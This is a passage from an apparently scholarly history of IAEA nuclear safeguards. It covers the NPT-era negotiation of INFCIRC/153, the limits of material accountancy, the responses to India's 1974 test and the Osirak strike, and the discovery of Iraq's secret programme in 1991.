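Articles III and IV continued the IAEA Statute's exchange of nuclear help for inspection. Article VI, on disarmament, was what the nuclear powers offered in return for other countries giving up weapons that the nuclear powers meant to keep for the time being. Non-nuclear countries that had already ratified when the treaty entered into force had to start safeguards talks within 180 days and finish them within another 18 months, but the nuclear powers had no deadline for disarmament, and nobody was responsible for checking their progress.

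By 5 March 1971, 63 countries without nuclear weapons had ratified the NPT, according to the IAEA (1971). In the 1940s Western delegates to the UN commission had called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any country to renounce atomic weapons without an assurance about all the others. Some of the 63 had little or no nuclear industry, so they were giving up little, and the countries with the most to give up were still waiting to ratify.

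The treaty counts as a nuclear power any country that exploded a device before 1967, which included France and China although neither had joined. None of the five had to accept inspection, and their competitors complained that this was unfair to civil industry. The United States and Britain therefore offered to put their civil nuclear activities under safeguards, to spread the inconvenience of inspection more evenly. Britain's agreement dates from 1976 and took effect on 14 August 1978, according to the European Commission's *UK/Euratom/IAEA Agreement* (1979). These offers could not show whether a nuclear power was making weapons, which it remained free to do.

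### The safeguards committee of 1970 and 1971

On 11 March 1970 the IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, sent members a draft model agreement. His staff had adapted it from the old rules, INFCIRC/66, after exploratory talks with Finland, which was eager to sign. The replies showed that industrial countries wanted a greater departure from those rules. In April, after a sharp argument, the Board set up a committee that any IAEA member could attend.

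Forty-eight countries took part, including Argentina, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all criticized the NPT and had little or no intention of signing it. Kurt Waldheim, later UN Secretary-General, chaired the first meetings. Bruno Straub, a Hungarian scientist, took over when Waldheim left for New York. Some NATO governments had misgivings about a chairman from the Soviet bloc, but Fischer thinks Straub did an outstanding job.

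The committee needed 82 sessions, according to West Germany's representative, Werner Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, a set of essays by five of the negotiators. He describes one camp of countries that had ratified the treaty, had few nuclear plants and wanted to meet the deadlines. Some of their allies would have been content with the existing rules. Another camp had large nuclear industries and had signed the treaty, but would not ratify it until the safeguards suited them. Countries that had not signed mainly wanted to avoid paying.

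The deadlines bound only countries that had ratified the treaty, which strengthened the industrial countries' bargaining position. West Germany and Japan could wait to ratify, while the superpowers needed both of them in the treaty.

The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe generally pressed for wide rights of access. The United States was thus siding with the Soviet Union against its allies. The Soviet delegates argued largely from theory because they had little practical experience of safeguards. Japan had more experience of being inspected than any other country.

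### What the industrial countries feared and won

West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries that they hoped would compete with American and British ones. An inspector with access to a whole plant might come from a competitor's country and see a manufacturing process worth copying. Inspections could also interrupt production. Companies in countries with nuclear weapons would face neither problem. Ungerer recalled the fear that safeguards would discriminate against countries like his in the peaceful use of nuclear energy and hold back their development and trade.

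Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, another of the five essayists, wanted to divide the nuclear industry into blocks so that inspectors could measure the material moving between them without disturbing the work inside. He thought inspectors could do much of their job by analysing this flow statistically, and that occasional human observations might not be the most reliable evidence. The Karlsruhe research centre in West Germany had developed much of the technical case for this approach. The preamble to the NPT already endorsed it, in non-binding language, by referring to instruments at "certain strategic points".

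The committee made it binding. INFCIRC/153, whose full title is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), has 116 paragraphs and differs from INFCIRC/66 as follows:

| | INFCIRC/66 | INFCIRC/153 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Particular plants and supplies, and material made with them | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities, once past mining and ore processing |
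| Routine access | Safeguarded material and the plants containing it | Records and agreed strategic points only |
| Inspection effort | A limit on the number of visits to smaller plants; access at all times to large ones | A limit on visits to the smallest plants and on inspector-days at all others |
| Agency discretion | The IAEA may decide on a special inspection and tell the Board afterwards | The IAEA must consult the country first and needs its agreement or a Board decision |

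A strategic point is a place where inspectors can measure nuclear material, or watch and contain it. Together, the points in a plant must give the IAEA all the information it needs under normal conditions. The negotiators gave different accounts of who chooses these points. Myron Kratzer, the chief American expert, wrote that the IAEA would select them, whereas Ungerer wrote that the IAEA and the country would define them jointly. The text supports Ungerer, because the points go into detailed arrangements that both parties must accept. Imai admitted that delegates sometimes understood the wording they had agreed on differently.

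A power reactor holding 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3% illustrates the limits on inspection effort. The IAEA's formula multiplies weight by the square of enrichment, which gives 90 effective kilograms. INFCIRC/66 gave inspectors access at all times to any reactor above 60 effective kilograms, whereas INFCIRC/153 allows 50 inspector-days a year for this one. The IAEA can pool the days for all the reactors in a country and use more of them at one site, but the country can ask for consultations if it thinks the effort is unduly concentrated.

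Plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5% have a much higher cap, of at least 450 inspector-days a year. Kratzer wrote that inspectors could be present continuously at a commercial reprocessing plant. The caps therefore probably restricted the IAEA less than the rule limiting inspectors to strategic points. It could still send enough people to the most sensitive plants, but they could not go wherever they liked once inside.

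Japan also tried to limit what inspectors could check. Each country would have to keep national accounts of its nuclear material, and Japan first proposed that the IAEA should verify only that this accounting system was operating, without verifying its findings. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors must be able to take their own measurements, and Japan and the Euratom countries gave way. In return, the IAEA has to make full use of the national system and consider how well it works, so a country with good accounts can expect fewer inspections.

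Other countries got smaller benefits. Uranium exporters kept inspectors away from their mines and ore concentrates, although they have to report exports. Poorer members' contributions to the cost of safeguards were, in practice, held at the 1971 level. France objected to how the committee divided these costs but later withdrew its reservation.

### The word "all" and the special inspection

INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. A country with an imported reactor under inspection and another it built itself must declare the uranium in both. Safeguards also last as long as the country stays in the NPT, whereas an agreement under INFCIRC/66 could expire.

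Agreements under INFCIRC/66 ruled out any military purpose, but the NPT bans only nuclear explosive devices and requires safeguards only on "peaceful" activities. A country may therefore withdraw uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine. The secretariat narrowed this gap by treating enrichment and reprocessing as not military in themselves, so a country cannot remove a whole chain of plants from safeguards merely by saying that it is making submarine fuel.

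The harder problem was how inspectors would know whether a country had declared everything. Within about a month of joining the system, the country sends an initial report on its nuclear material. Until the country and the IAEA agree on strategic points, inspectors may go anywhere that this report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates there is nuclear material. After that, their routine visits follow the agreed list, which will not include a secret plant. Kratzer wanted the IAEA to have as much information as possible, but the final text allows it to require only the minimum it needs.

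South Africa wanted to go further and confine the IAEA to material that a country had reported and anything derived from it. Otto Lendvai, the Hungarian delegate, replied that this would let each country decide what to declare. Most delegations agreed with him and rejected the proposal. Röhrlich concludes that the committee intended the IAEA to be able to question a country's declaration. The vote is good evidence for that conclusion. It is weaker evidence that anyone expected inspectors to look for undeclared activities, because the committee also deleted a definition of "verification" from the text and gave inspectors no routine means of looking for them. In the 1990s the same issue returned as a distinction between correctness (whether a declaration is accurate) and completeness (whether it includes everything).

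The way around the agreed list was the special inspection, which works in steps:

1. The IAEA concludes that it cannot do its job with what the country has told it and what routine inspections have found.
2. It consults the country immediately and can go to additional places if the country agrees.
3. If the country refuses, either side can seek arbitration. The Board can also decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the country to grant it without waiting for the dispute to end.
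4. If the country still refuses, the Board can find that the IAEA is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, and report the case to the Security Council.

Under the IAEA's 1968 rules, INFCIRC/66, inspectors could make a special inspection whenever a report suggested one was desirable or something unforeseen required quick action, but the rules applied only to safeguarded items. INFCIRC/153 made the procedure slower and gave the country more chances to resist, but it allowed special inspections at places the country had never declared. Ungerer told the committee that special inspections were "the most delicate area in the whole inspection process".

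The committee had modest expectations of the safeguards system. Under the NPT, safeguards are meant to help prevent diversion. Alexander Baxter of Australia pointed out that they could do nothing about other ways of getting a bomb, and the Italian delegate added that they could only detect diversion, not prevent it. INFCIRC/153 therefore set the aim as "timely detection" of diversion, in the hope that the risk of being caught would deter governments from trying.

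Many delegates, especially those from industrial countries and uranium producers, spoke of a "climate of confidence". Such a climate suited countries that wanted inspectors to rely on their declarations. The political scientist George Quester warned in 1970 that inspectors could become too friendly with the companies they checked, as national regulators often did. But the IAEA did not begin rotating its inspectors until the 1980s.

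### Two inspectorates in Western Europe

INFCIRC/153 was a model agreement, and West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were unwilling to sign it unchanged. All five belonged to Euratom, which already inspected their plants. When they signed the NPT, they had declared that safeguards must not affect Euratom's rights and duties. The preamble to an agreement reproduced by Law Insider records this condition.

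The five wanted Euratom to apply the safeguards and the IAEA only to spot-check its work. Fischer recalls that the IAEA's negotiators did not know of this instruction when the talks began. They could not accept the arrangement, because the NPT gave the IAEA the task of applying safeguards. It would also have defeated the Soviet Union's main purpose, since West Germany's own partners would have been inspecting it.

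France, Euratom's sixth founding member, had the bomb and stayed out of the NPT. It did not want the IAEA to gain influence over French plants through Euratom's inspections, so it demanded an exemption from those inspections before it would let the talks begin.

Under the agreement signed on 5 April 1973, the IAEA and Euratom both inspect. The IAEA applies its own safeguards, based on INFCIRC/153, and Euratom applies a largely similar system. Euratom's inspectors spend more days at each plant than the IAEA's, and a protocol coordinates their work to avoid duplication. The IAEA therefore kept the right to reach its own conclusions, but accepted a smaller presence than Euratom's in some of the world's most advanced nuclear industries.

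Japan had insisted from the start on equal treatment and got an agreement very similar to Euratom's. The special protocol would apply only if Japan built a national system as technically effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators said that these arrangements had purely technical and organisational grounds, a claim Fischer calls a "convenient fiction". The IAEA accepted the arrangements to secure West German and Japanese ratification.

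The IAEA's safeguards agreement with Euratom came into force in February 1977 and its agreement with Japan that December, more than nine years after the NPT had opened for signature. Disputes about how to apply safeguards at particular European plants continued until March 1979.

### Was there a shock behind the treaty?

China's nuclear test in October 1964 helps explain the treaty's timing better than its terms. The test showed that a relatively poor country could make a bomb, and it made governments more worried about which country would be next. Röhrlich thinks it gave momentum to the effort to extend safeguards, but the Irish proposal and the Soviet change of policy had both come earlier. Inspectors had not missed anything in China, because the IAEA had no safeguards there. The treaty also counted China among the nuclear powers and did not require it to give up its bomb.

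Fear of a West German bomb explains much more of the terms. It gave the Soviet Union a reason to insist on inspection, and it gave West Germany the leverage to limit inspections to strategic points and secure a role for Euratom. But the fear had been a motive for bargaining for years, and nothing happened in West Germany that could count as a shock. If every lasting worry counted as one, the shock explanation would fit any reform.

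The largest extension of safeguards coverage between 1957 and 1997 therefore came without an exposed failure. This is a serious problem for the claim that the IAEA gains power only after something goes wrong. Defenders of the claim can reply that the NPT sent inspectors to more places without making them better at finding undeclared activities, and that governments postponed that harder reform until a failure forced them to act. The reply is reasonable, but it limits the claim to methods for finding undeclared activities and leaves the growth of the rest of the safeguards system unexplained.

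The planned account has more support here than the outcome suggests. In 1966 Norway proposed that all countries without nuclear weapons should put their entire programmes under safeguards. From 1967 to 1969 the IAEA's experts studied how to check a country's whole nuclear industry, and in 1969 the agency created a division for safeguards research. Fischer adds that the inspections of the 1960s did much to prepare the agency for its new task. Most of this preparation, however, began when the NPT was already under negotiation. The founders had not provided for a duty to declare everything, and the secretariat could not have created one.

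The reserved powers are mixed evidence of a plan. The use of Thailand's clause fits one, whether or not anyone intended the clause for this purpose. But the committee cut back the access set out in the Statute, and kept some of it only for special inspections.

The committee that drafted INFCIRC/153 started work because the NPT had entered into force and set deadlines for safeguards agreements, not because of a crisis.

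Bargaining best explains which states pushed for the treaty and what the others received. The superpowers wanted the treaty and conceded little beyond a promise to negotiate on disarmament and the American offer to open civil plants to inspection. West Germany and Japan gave up the option of building a bomb and accepted inspection of their whole civil nuclear industries, in return for limits on where inspectors could go and how long they could stay. Because INFCIRC/153 became the model for the safeguards agreements of the NPT's other members, limits meant to protect West German and Japanese trade secrets also applied in countries that had few such secrets.

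## How material accountancy worked and what it could not see, 1972 to 1990

INFCIRC/153 made accounts of nuclear material the main tool of safeguards, supported by seals and cameras. Over the next two decades, the IAEA developed this into a routine, with numerical goals for how much missing material inspectors should detect and how soon. The routine was good at checking whether a country's declarations were correct, but much weaker at checking whether they were complete.

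### Keeping the books on a plant

To begin safeguards at a plant, the country filled in a questionnaire about the plant's design, and inspectors checked the answers on site. The country and the IAEA then agreed on a document that set out the procedures for inspecting the plant.

They also divided the plant into one or more material balance areas, an idea that Fischer traces to the expert studies of 1967 to 1969. A balance area is a part of a plant where the operator can measure everything that goes in or out and take stock of what is inside. A fuel factory might have one for its store of incoming material and another for its production line. The accounts for each area went through the same steps:

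1. The operator measured any nuclear material that entered or left the area and recorded the change.
2. A national authority collected these records and reported the changes to the IAEA.
3. At intervals, the operator took a physical inventory by counting or measuring everything in the area.
4. Inspectors compared the plant's records with the country's reports and measured some of the material themselves.
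5. The IAEA worked out how far the measured stock differed from the stock in the books.

A country could also try to cheat by using more than one plant. Carlson and colleagues describe how the IAEA compared the sender's report of a transfer with the receiver's. The agency also allowed for the chance of a country borrowing material from one plant to fill a gap at another during an inspection. Inspectors often had to use the operator's instruments, so the agency developed ways to make sure the readings were genuine. It sent samples to national laboratories as well as its own, partly to reassure countries that the results were not biased.

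Seals and cameras were especially useful between inventories at power reactors, where inspectors could count the fuel assemblies and cameras could record anyone moving them. Accountancy was hardest in plants that handled nuclear material as a liquid, gas or powder, which inspectors could not count item by item.

### Material unaccounted for

The gap between the books and the measured stock has a name, "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

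MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a factory that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 55 kg. Its books should show 105 kg. If the operator measures 103 kg at the end of the year, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg.

Somebody may have taken those 2 kg, or they may be stuck in the pipes or have left with the waste. They may also never have existed, because all four figures come from measurements that are slightly wrong. MUF can be negative, when the operator finds more plutonium than the books show. Inspectors therefore had to judge whether measurement error could explain the MUF. If it could not, and the country had no good explanation, they did not have to prove that the material had gone into a bomb, because removal for an unknown purpose also counts as diversion.

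### How much material, and how soon

Since every such plant has some MUF, the IAEA had to decide how large a loss mattered. It chose the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the making of one explosive device cannot be excluded. The figure allows for losses during processing, so it is not the same as a critical mass. The IAEA also set timeliness goals, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a form it could use in a weapon. Carlson and colleagues list the main values:

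| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month, or 3 months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

A standing group of outside experts advised the IAEA on these values. The Director General had appointed the group in 1975 as part of an understanding with Japan. Its members served in a personal capacity, but Fischer says their recommendations in practice reflected the policies of the countries most concerned with safeguards. He traces the significant quantities to a United Nations study of the mid-1960s. By 1997 many people thought a country with moderate skills could make a bomb with less material. Lowering the figures would have meant more inspections and higher costs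 everywhere, and made the goals harder to meet.

Hans Gruemm, who headed the agency's safeguards department, wrote in *Safeguarding the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Principles of IAEA Safeguards* (1983) that the agency first put its goals into numbers in 1977. He acknowledged that it later adopted inspection goals it could attain with the methods available. Those goals therefore depended on what inspectors could manage as well as on what a bomb-maker would need.

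### Why a large plant defeats the arithmetic

A hypothetical reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the standard error of its annual balance is 1% of that, or 80 kg. Even if nobody takes anything, the material unaccounted for (MUF) will often be tens of kilograms above or below zero.

If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they must set the alarm threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero, at about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to understate the loss as to overstate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger. The total is about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. The theft of a single significant quantity would have about a 6% chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 5% when nothing was missing.

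Better measurement lowers the smallest loss that accountancy can detect, but not by enough. Carlson and colleagues give 0.1% as the typical accuracy when an IAEA chemist measures the plutonium in a sample today. Even if the whole balance were that accurate, which is very unlikely given all the pipes and tanks, a loss would have to reach about 26 kg to be detected.

Inspectors can also close the balance more often. A monthly balance covers about 667 kg and has an error of 6.7 kg, so inspectors could detect a loss of 22 kg within a month. This is a large improvement against what the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, in which somebody removes a lot of material at once, but it helps less against protracted diversion, in which somebody removes a little at a time. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out over the year, and the detectable annual loss falls to about 76 kg. If they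 all come from the same badly calibrated instrument, they add up, and the detectable annual loss is 264 kg again. Twelve tests a year with a 5% false-alarm rate would also produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. Each balance also requires a new inventory, which may mean stopping the plant.

Seals, cameras and radiation monitors supplement accountancy, and they do not become less accurate as a plant gets bigger. A person who wants to remove plutonium has to carry it through a door or pump it through a pipe, and inspectors can watch both. Experts knew at the time that the throughput of large reprocessing plants would be too great for accountancy to detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year, and groups of governments worked with the IAEA on guidelines for these plants.

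### Two assumptions about cheats

These safeguards applied to declared material. The IAEA did consider that a country might have secret plants, and it set its timeliness goals on the assumption that a country could process diverted material in them. But the reasoning at the time was that a secret plant would need material from a declared plant or send material to one, and that inspectors would then find a discrepancy in the accounts, a broken seal or uranium that should not have been there.

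A country could avoid detection by keeping its weapons programme separate from its declared facilities. Suppose it has a declared power reactor but also mines uranium in secret, enriches it at a hidden plant and never moves material between the plant and the reactor. The reactor's opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock are all correct, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. Even perfect instruments at the reactor would not reveal the secret uranium, because it never enters the reactor's accounts. Material accountancy can test whether the declared figures are correct, but not whether the country has declared all its nuclear material.

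IAEA officials knew this. Carlson and colleagues report that the officials saw no practical way to find such a programme with the methods they had. The officials also thought that governments would not accept a search for one. In 1983 Gruemm described a police force of "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" as universally unacceptable, and said that nobody had suggested one. He pointed out that governments might have their own ways to find secret plants. A government with evidence was expected to pass it to the IAEA, which could then investigate.

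This second line of defence was weaker than it sounded. Before 1991, Fischer writes, governments were reluctant to give intelligence to any international body, because it might expose their sources or reveal what their satellites could detect. Without that intelligence, the agency did not know where to look, so its power to make special inspections was of little use.

The IAEA's annual statements covered only the material under its safeguards. For 1986 it reported no sign that a significant amount of "safeguarded nuclear material" had been diverted, and concluded that this material had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. It did not claim that countries had no other material, a distinction that a hurried reader could easily miss. By then Iraq had been working on its secret programme for about five years.

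Meanwhile the agency kept improving its checks of declared material. Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, recalls serving as technical secretary of a three-year project, begun in 1987, to write uniform criteria for what inspectors should do at each type of plant. The criteria were the same for every country because, as Carlson explains, safeguards rested on the hypothesis that every country posed the same low but non-zero risk of diversion. This protected the agency from charges of bias, but it also meant that countries with large nuclear industries got most of the inspections, and some of them complained that they were over-inspected. Larrimore still defends the criteria, but says they suited countries that were keeping their promises and were not enough for countries that were breaking them.

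### India's test and the exporters

India's nuclear test of May 1974, which India called peaceful, frightened governments. The plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor, which had never been under IAEA safeguards, so the test did not expose a mistake by inspectors.

That claim did lead to a change in IAEA agreements. Item-specific agreements had banned the use of safeguarded items for "any military purpose", which left room to argue that peaceful nuclear explosions were allowed. Argentina and Brazil were already arguing that the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America allowed them to carry out such explosions. There is no significant technical difference between a peaceful nuclear explosive and a weapon. In 1975 the secretariat asked Spain, then outside the NPT, to rule out every kind of nuclear explosive in its new agreement. The Spanish negotiators did not want to be the first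 to depart from the old wording, so they put the promise in an exchange of letters. Later agreements with countries outside the NPT included it in the text. The change closed the loophole but gave inspectors no additional access.

The larger response came from the exporters. The Zangger Committee, named after its Swiss chairman, had been working since 1971 on a list of goods that NPT members would export only under safeguards, and it published the list in September 1974. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting in London in 1975, and historians usually explain it as a reaction to India's 1974 nuclear test. It included France, a major exporter that had stayed out of the NPT.

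The London guidelines extended safeguards from equipment to knowledge. If a country imported a reprocessing or enrichment plant and then copied the technology, it had to put the copy under safeguards too. The IAEA wrote this rule into agreements covering French sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West German sales to Brazil of reactors and of enrichment and reprocessing technology. In Brazil's case, any plant built within 20 years that used essentially the same process would count as a copy. Nobody ever tested the rule, and Fischer thinks it far-fetched because it depended mainly on importers reporting their own copies.

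American pressure did more than the new clauses to stop these sales. South Korea cancelled its contract. France cancelled the one with Pakistan, but only after handing over the blueprints. West Germany and Brazil refused to give up theirs, but it largely failed for commercial and technical reasons. Export controls also had some of the same weakness as accountancy, because engineers who trained on a safeguarded plant could use their experience in a secret programme. Fischer cites reports that this happened in Brazil, where people who had learned to handle uranium gas for the German process used that knowledge in an unsafeguarded centrifuge programme.

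Other proposals would have gone further. The United States promoted reprocessing and enrichment plants that several countries would own jointly, so that each country's staff could watch the others. The IAEA published a thorough study of the idea, but no government adopted it. Pierre Huet, who had run Western Europe's joint nuclear projects, observed that governments would share a plant only while it was far from profitable.

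Unlike the IAEA, the suppliers could act without India's consent by changing their terms of sale. But they were cautious about restricting their own trade, and did not require buyers outside the NPT to put all their nuclear material under safeguards until after the 1991 Gulf War.

### The attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a 40-megawatt research reactor that France had built at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards but had not started running. France had delivered 12.3 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, about half of what the IAEA thought a country would need to make its first bomb.

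Israel argued that Iraq would make plutonium by surrounding the reactor core with natural uranium, since a reactor burning highly enriched uranium makes very little plutonium in its own fuel. The operators would put this blanket in place after each inspection and remove it just before the next. With only two inspections a year, they would have months to work undisturbed.

Fischer reports that Gruemm rejected this scenario. The blanket would need large fittings that inspectors could not miss, and the cameras the IAEA planned to install would record the operators moving it. To make enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year, Iraq would also need several new cores of French fuel annually. French engineers were due to stay at the reactor for several years, and the agency had intended to inspect every two weeks once the entire first load of fuel had arrived.

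The Board of Governors condemned the attack and expressed continuing confidence in safeguards. In an IAEA article, Gruemm wrote that inspectors should not speculate about any country's intentions, and compared them to airport guards, who have to search well-dressed passengers too. This is a reasonable rule for an agency that has to treat its members equally, but it did not address Israel's worry about Iraq in particular.

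Fischer thinks that inspectors would have caught Iraq making a significant amount of plutonium at Osirak. He also accepts, with hindsight, that Iraq wanted a bomb. If he is right on both points, Israel understood Iraq's intentions but was probably wrong about the reactor. The inspectors could not find out more because they saw only one end of the Tuwaitha site. A high earth bank hid much of the rest, including buildings that Iraq used for its weapons programme.

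The attack also drew attention to how the IAEA decided how often to inspect. It counted the material in each reactor separately. Iraq had highly enriched uranium in a Soviet-supplied reactor as well as the French fuel, and together they were enough for one weapon. Fischer estimates that the combined stock would have justified four to twelve inspections a year. He says that counting by reactor made no political sense, since a government in a hurry to build a weapon would use all the material it had. The IAEA could have inspected more often without new legal powers, but Iraq was still getting only two inspections a year before the Gulf War.

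### Extra checks by agreement

In September 1981 Director General Sigvard Eklund told the Board, for the first time, that the IAEA could not verify that nobody was diverting fuel from two safeguarded reactors. They were the Kanupp power station in Pakistan and an Indian reactor of the same Canadian type. Kanupp had once used only Canadian fuel, which was already under safeguards when it left Canada, so inspectors knew how much was going in. But by 1981 Pakistan could make its own fuel. The IAEA asked for additional measures, and Pakistan replied that its agreement did not provide for them.

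Eklund stressed that he was not accusing anyone of a breach, but the announcement put pressure on both governments, and they eventually accepted the extra checks. Fischer says this took nine months, but the official statement he quotes mentions progress since the end of 1982, so it probably took longer. The inspectors had lost sight of some fuel and regained sight of it through negotiation, without any change to the agreements.

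Enrichment plants needed a more elaborate negotiation. The rules of the 1960s had left them out, but the agreements with Euratom and Japan brought them under safeguards from 1977. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* identifies the main danger inside a declared centrifuge plant as the operator rearranging it to make highly enriched uranium. If the operator also feeds it undeclared uranium, the accounts of declared material will still balance, so inspectors need to see the centrifuges themselves. But companies wanted to protect their designs from competitors, and governments did not want inspectors to learn how to build machines that could make bomb material.

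Between 1980 and 1983, Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany worked on this problem with the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. They agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year. The operators accepted visits to the most secret part of their plants in return for that limit and the assurance that their main competitors would face the same rules. INFCIRC/153 already permitted unannounced inspections, so this was an agreement on how to use an existing power.

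The project started because new plants were opening and the countries that owned the technology had an interest in settling the rules themselves. It began before the attack on Osirak, and Osirak used a different technology. The project is one of the period's clearest examples of safeguards being strengthened through bargaining.

### Shocks that left inspectors' powers alone

India's nuclear test in 1974 and Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 both caused alarm, but neither led to wider legal powers for the IAEA. This counts against the view that alarm alone is enough to expand those powers. Defenders of the shock explanation can answer that neither event showed inspectors failing at a task they had been given. India had used an unsafeguarded reactor, and nobody had found a violation at Osirak. Many governments probably saw the Osirak bombing as an attack on safeguards, which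 gave them a reason to defend the system rather than criticise it.

This answer is plausible, but it makes the explanation much narrower, because a failure now counts only if a country had promised to declare everything and somebody proved that it broke that promise. Before 1992, only the exposure of Iraq's programme clearly meets both conditions, so it is hard to know whether they describe a general pattern or just that case.

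The bargaining account better explains the form of the response. After 1974, governments tightened their export terms, which they could change on their own. When the IAEA gained more access in these years, it did so in countries that had something to gain or were under pressure, and usually only at particular plants.

The record of these years also counts against the most hopeful version of the planned account, in which an agency that has started to grow tends to keep closing gaps. The IAEA became more capable between 1972 and 1990, with better instruments, its own laboratory network, computerised reports and numerical goals. But nearly all of that effort went into checking declared material, because its members had given it that job and it measured its success by how well it did it. The new criteria that the secretariat sent to governments in 1990 would not have helped inspectors find the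 Iraqi programme, which they uncovered in 1991, the year the criteria took effect.

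## Iraq, South Africa and North Korea: what inspectors missed and what they caught, 1991 to 1993

On 3 April 1991, five weeks after fighting in the Gulf War stopped, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687. It ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear material usable in weapons and any related plants and equipment, and asked the IAEA to inspect them and plan their destruction or removal. Iraq answered on 18 April that it had no such material, although IAEA inspectors had been checking the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors for years. Nine days later it admitted having some material and facilities that the agency had not known about.

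Director General Hans Blix set up an Action Team of six people, two of them clerical staff, to run the inspections. They worked under the Security Council's authority rather than Iraq's safeguards agreement, and had far broader rights than safeguards inspectors. They could go anywhere in the country without notice, take photographs and samples, and carry documents away. Iraq had just lost a war and was in a weak position to refuse.

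### How inspectors found the programme

The first inspection, in May 1991, produced suspicions but no proof. Thorne (1992), a member of the Action Team, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that bombing had disabled every important building at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad. The Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings of equipment. In one area, someone seemed to have wrecked them further and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide what had gone on there. At another site, Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply, which did not fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there. Information from governments had led them to look for centrifuges, but Tarmiya used a different method of enriching uranium.

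An Iraqi scientist who defected early in 1991 had already said that Iraq was using electromagnetic isotope separation to enrich uranium. In this method, a calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of uranium-238, so the two can land in separate collectors. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War but dropped them for a more economical process, which made the scientist's claim hard to believe. But just after the first inspection, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American calutron programme studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets.

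A second team went to find the magnets in June. Guards kept the inspectors out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While some inspectors argued at the gate, two climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July, as pressure grew for stronger sanctions, Iraq declared that it had worked on enrichment with calutrons, centrifuges and a chemical process.

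Outside information continued to guide the search. Iraq's April declaration had dealt mainly with Tuwaitha, according to an inspection report published by the United Nations. The UN Special Commission, which was disarming Iraq of its other banned weapons, picked further sites that seemed suspicious. In September, intelligence led the sixth inspection team to two buildings in central Baghdad, where it seized documents on weapon design. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi officials held the team in a parking lot for four days. One of the documents, a progress report, described work on an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze the fissile core, and on the device that supplies the first neutrons.

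### How far Iraq had got

The secret programme had probably begun in 1981. Fischer cites French and other estimates that it involved many thousands of people and would have cost more than $10 billion in an industrialised country, though Iraq's actual spending may have differed. Iraq had also tried a fourth enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, and abandoned it in 1987.

Iraq's efforts had not yet produced enough fissile material for a bomb. It had secretly separated only about six grams of plutonium. Rolf Ekeus, who headed the Special Commission, estimated in 1991 that Iraq might have had enough material for one device within 12 to 18 months. Fischer points out that this depended on whether the calutron plants could run at full capacity without breaking down. In April 1992, weapon designers from the United States, Russia, Britain and France studied the captured documents and, according to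 a press report, thought that Iraq was at least three years from a crude weapon. Both estimates can be right, because a country with enough material must still build a working bomb.

The reactor fuel under safeguards offered Iraq a quicker way to make a bomb. In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then invited an IAEA delegation to Baghdad to receive information that, it said, Kamel had ordered officials to withhold. The IAEA reported that Iraq had started a crash programme shortly after invading Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq planned to take the French and Soviet reactor fuel after one of the twice-yearly inspections, enrich the Soviet fuel further, and make a single bomb from both.

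Fischer considers the plan implausible for technical reasons, but inspectors might not have noticed the missing fuel for six months. Four visits a year would have cut that to three months. Iraq did not carry out the plan, and after the war the inspectors accounted for all the material that had been under safeguards. The accounting for declared material was therefore correct, but this is poor evidence that inspections had deterred Iraq, because its government was ready to take the fuel when it wanted a bomb quickly.

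The late discovery of this plan also shows how much inspectors can miss. They still did not know about it in September 1994, although they had sweeping legal rights, had spent more than 2,500 inspector-days in Iraq and had visited 151 sites.

### The buildings next door

Before the war, inspectors at Tuwaitha checked two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store. These areas occupied little more than a quarter of the site. According to Fischer, Tuwaitha had more than 80 other structures, many of them hidden behind an earth bank.

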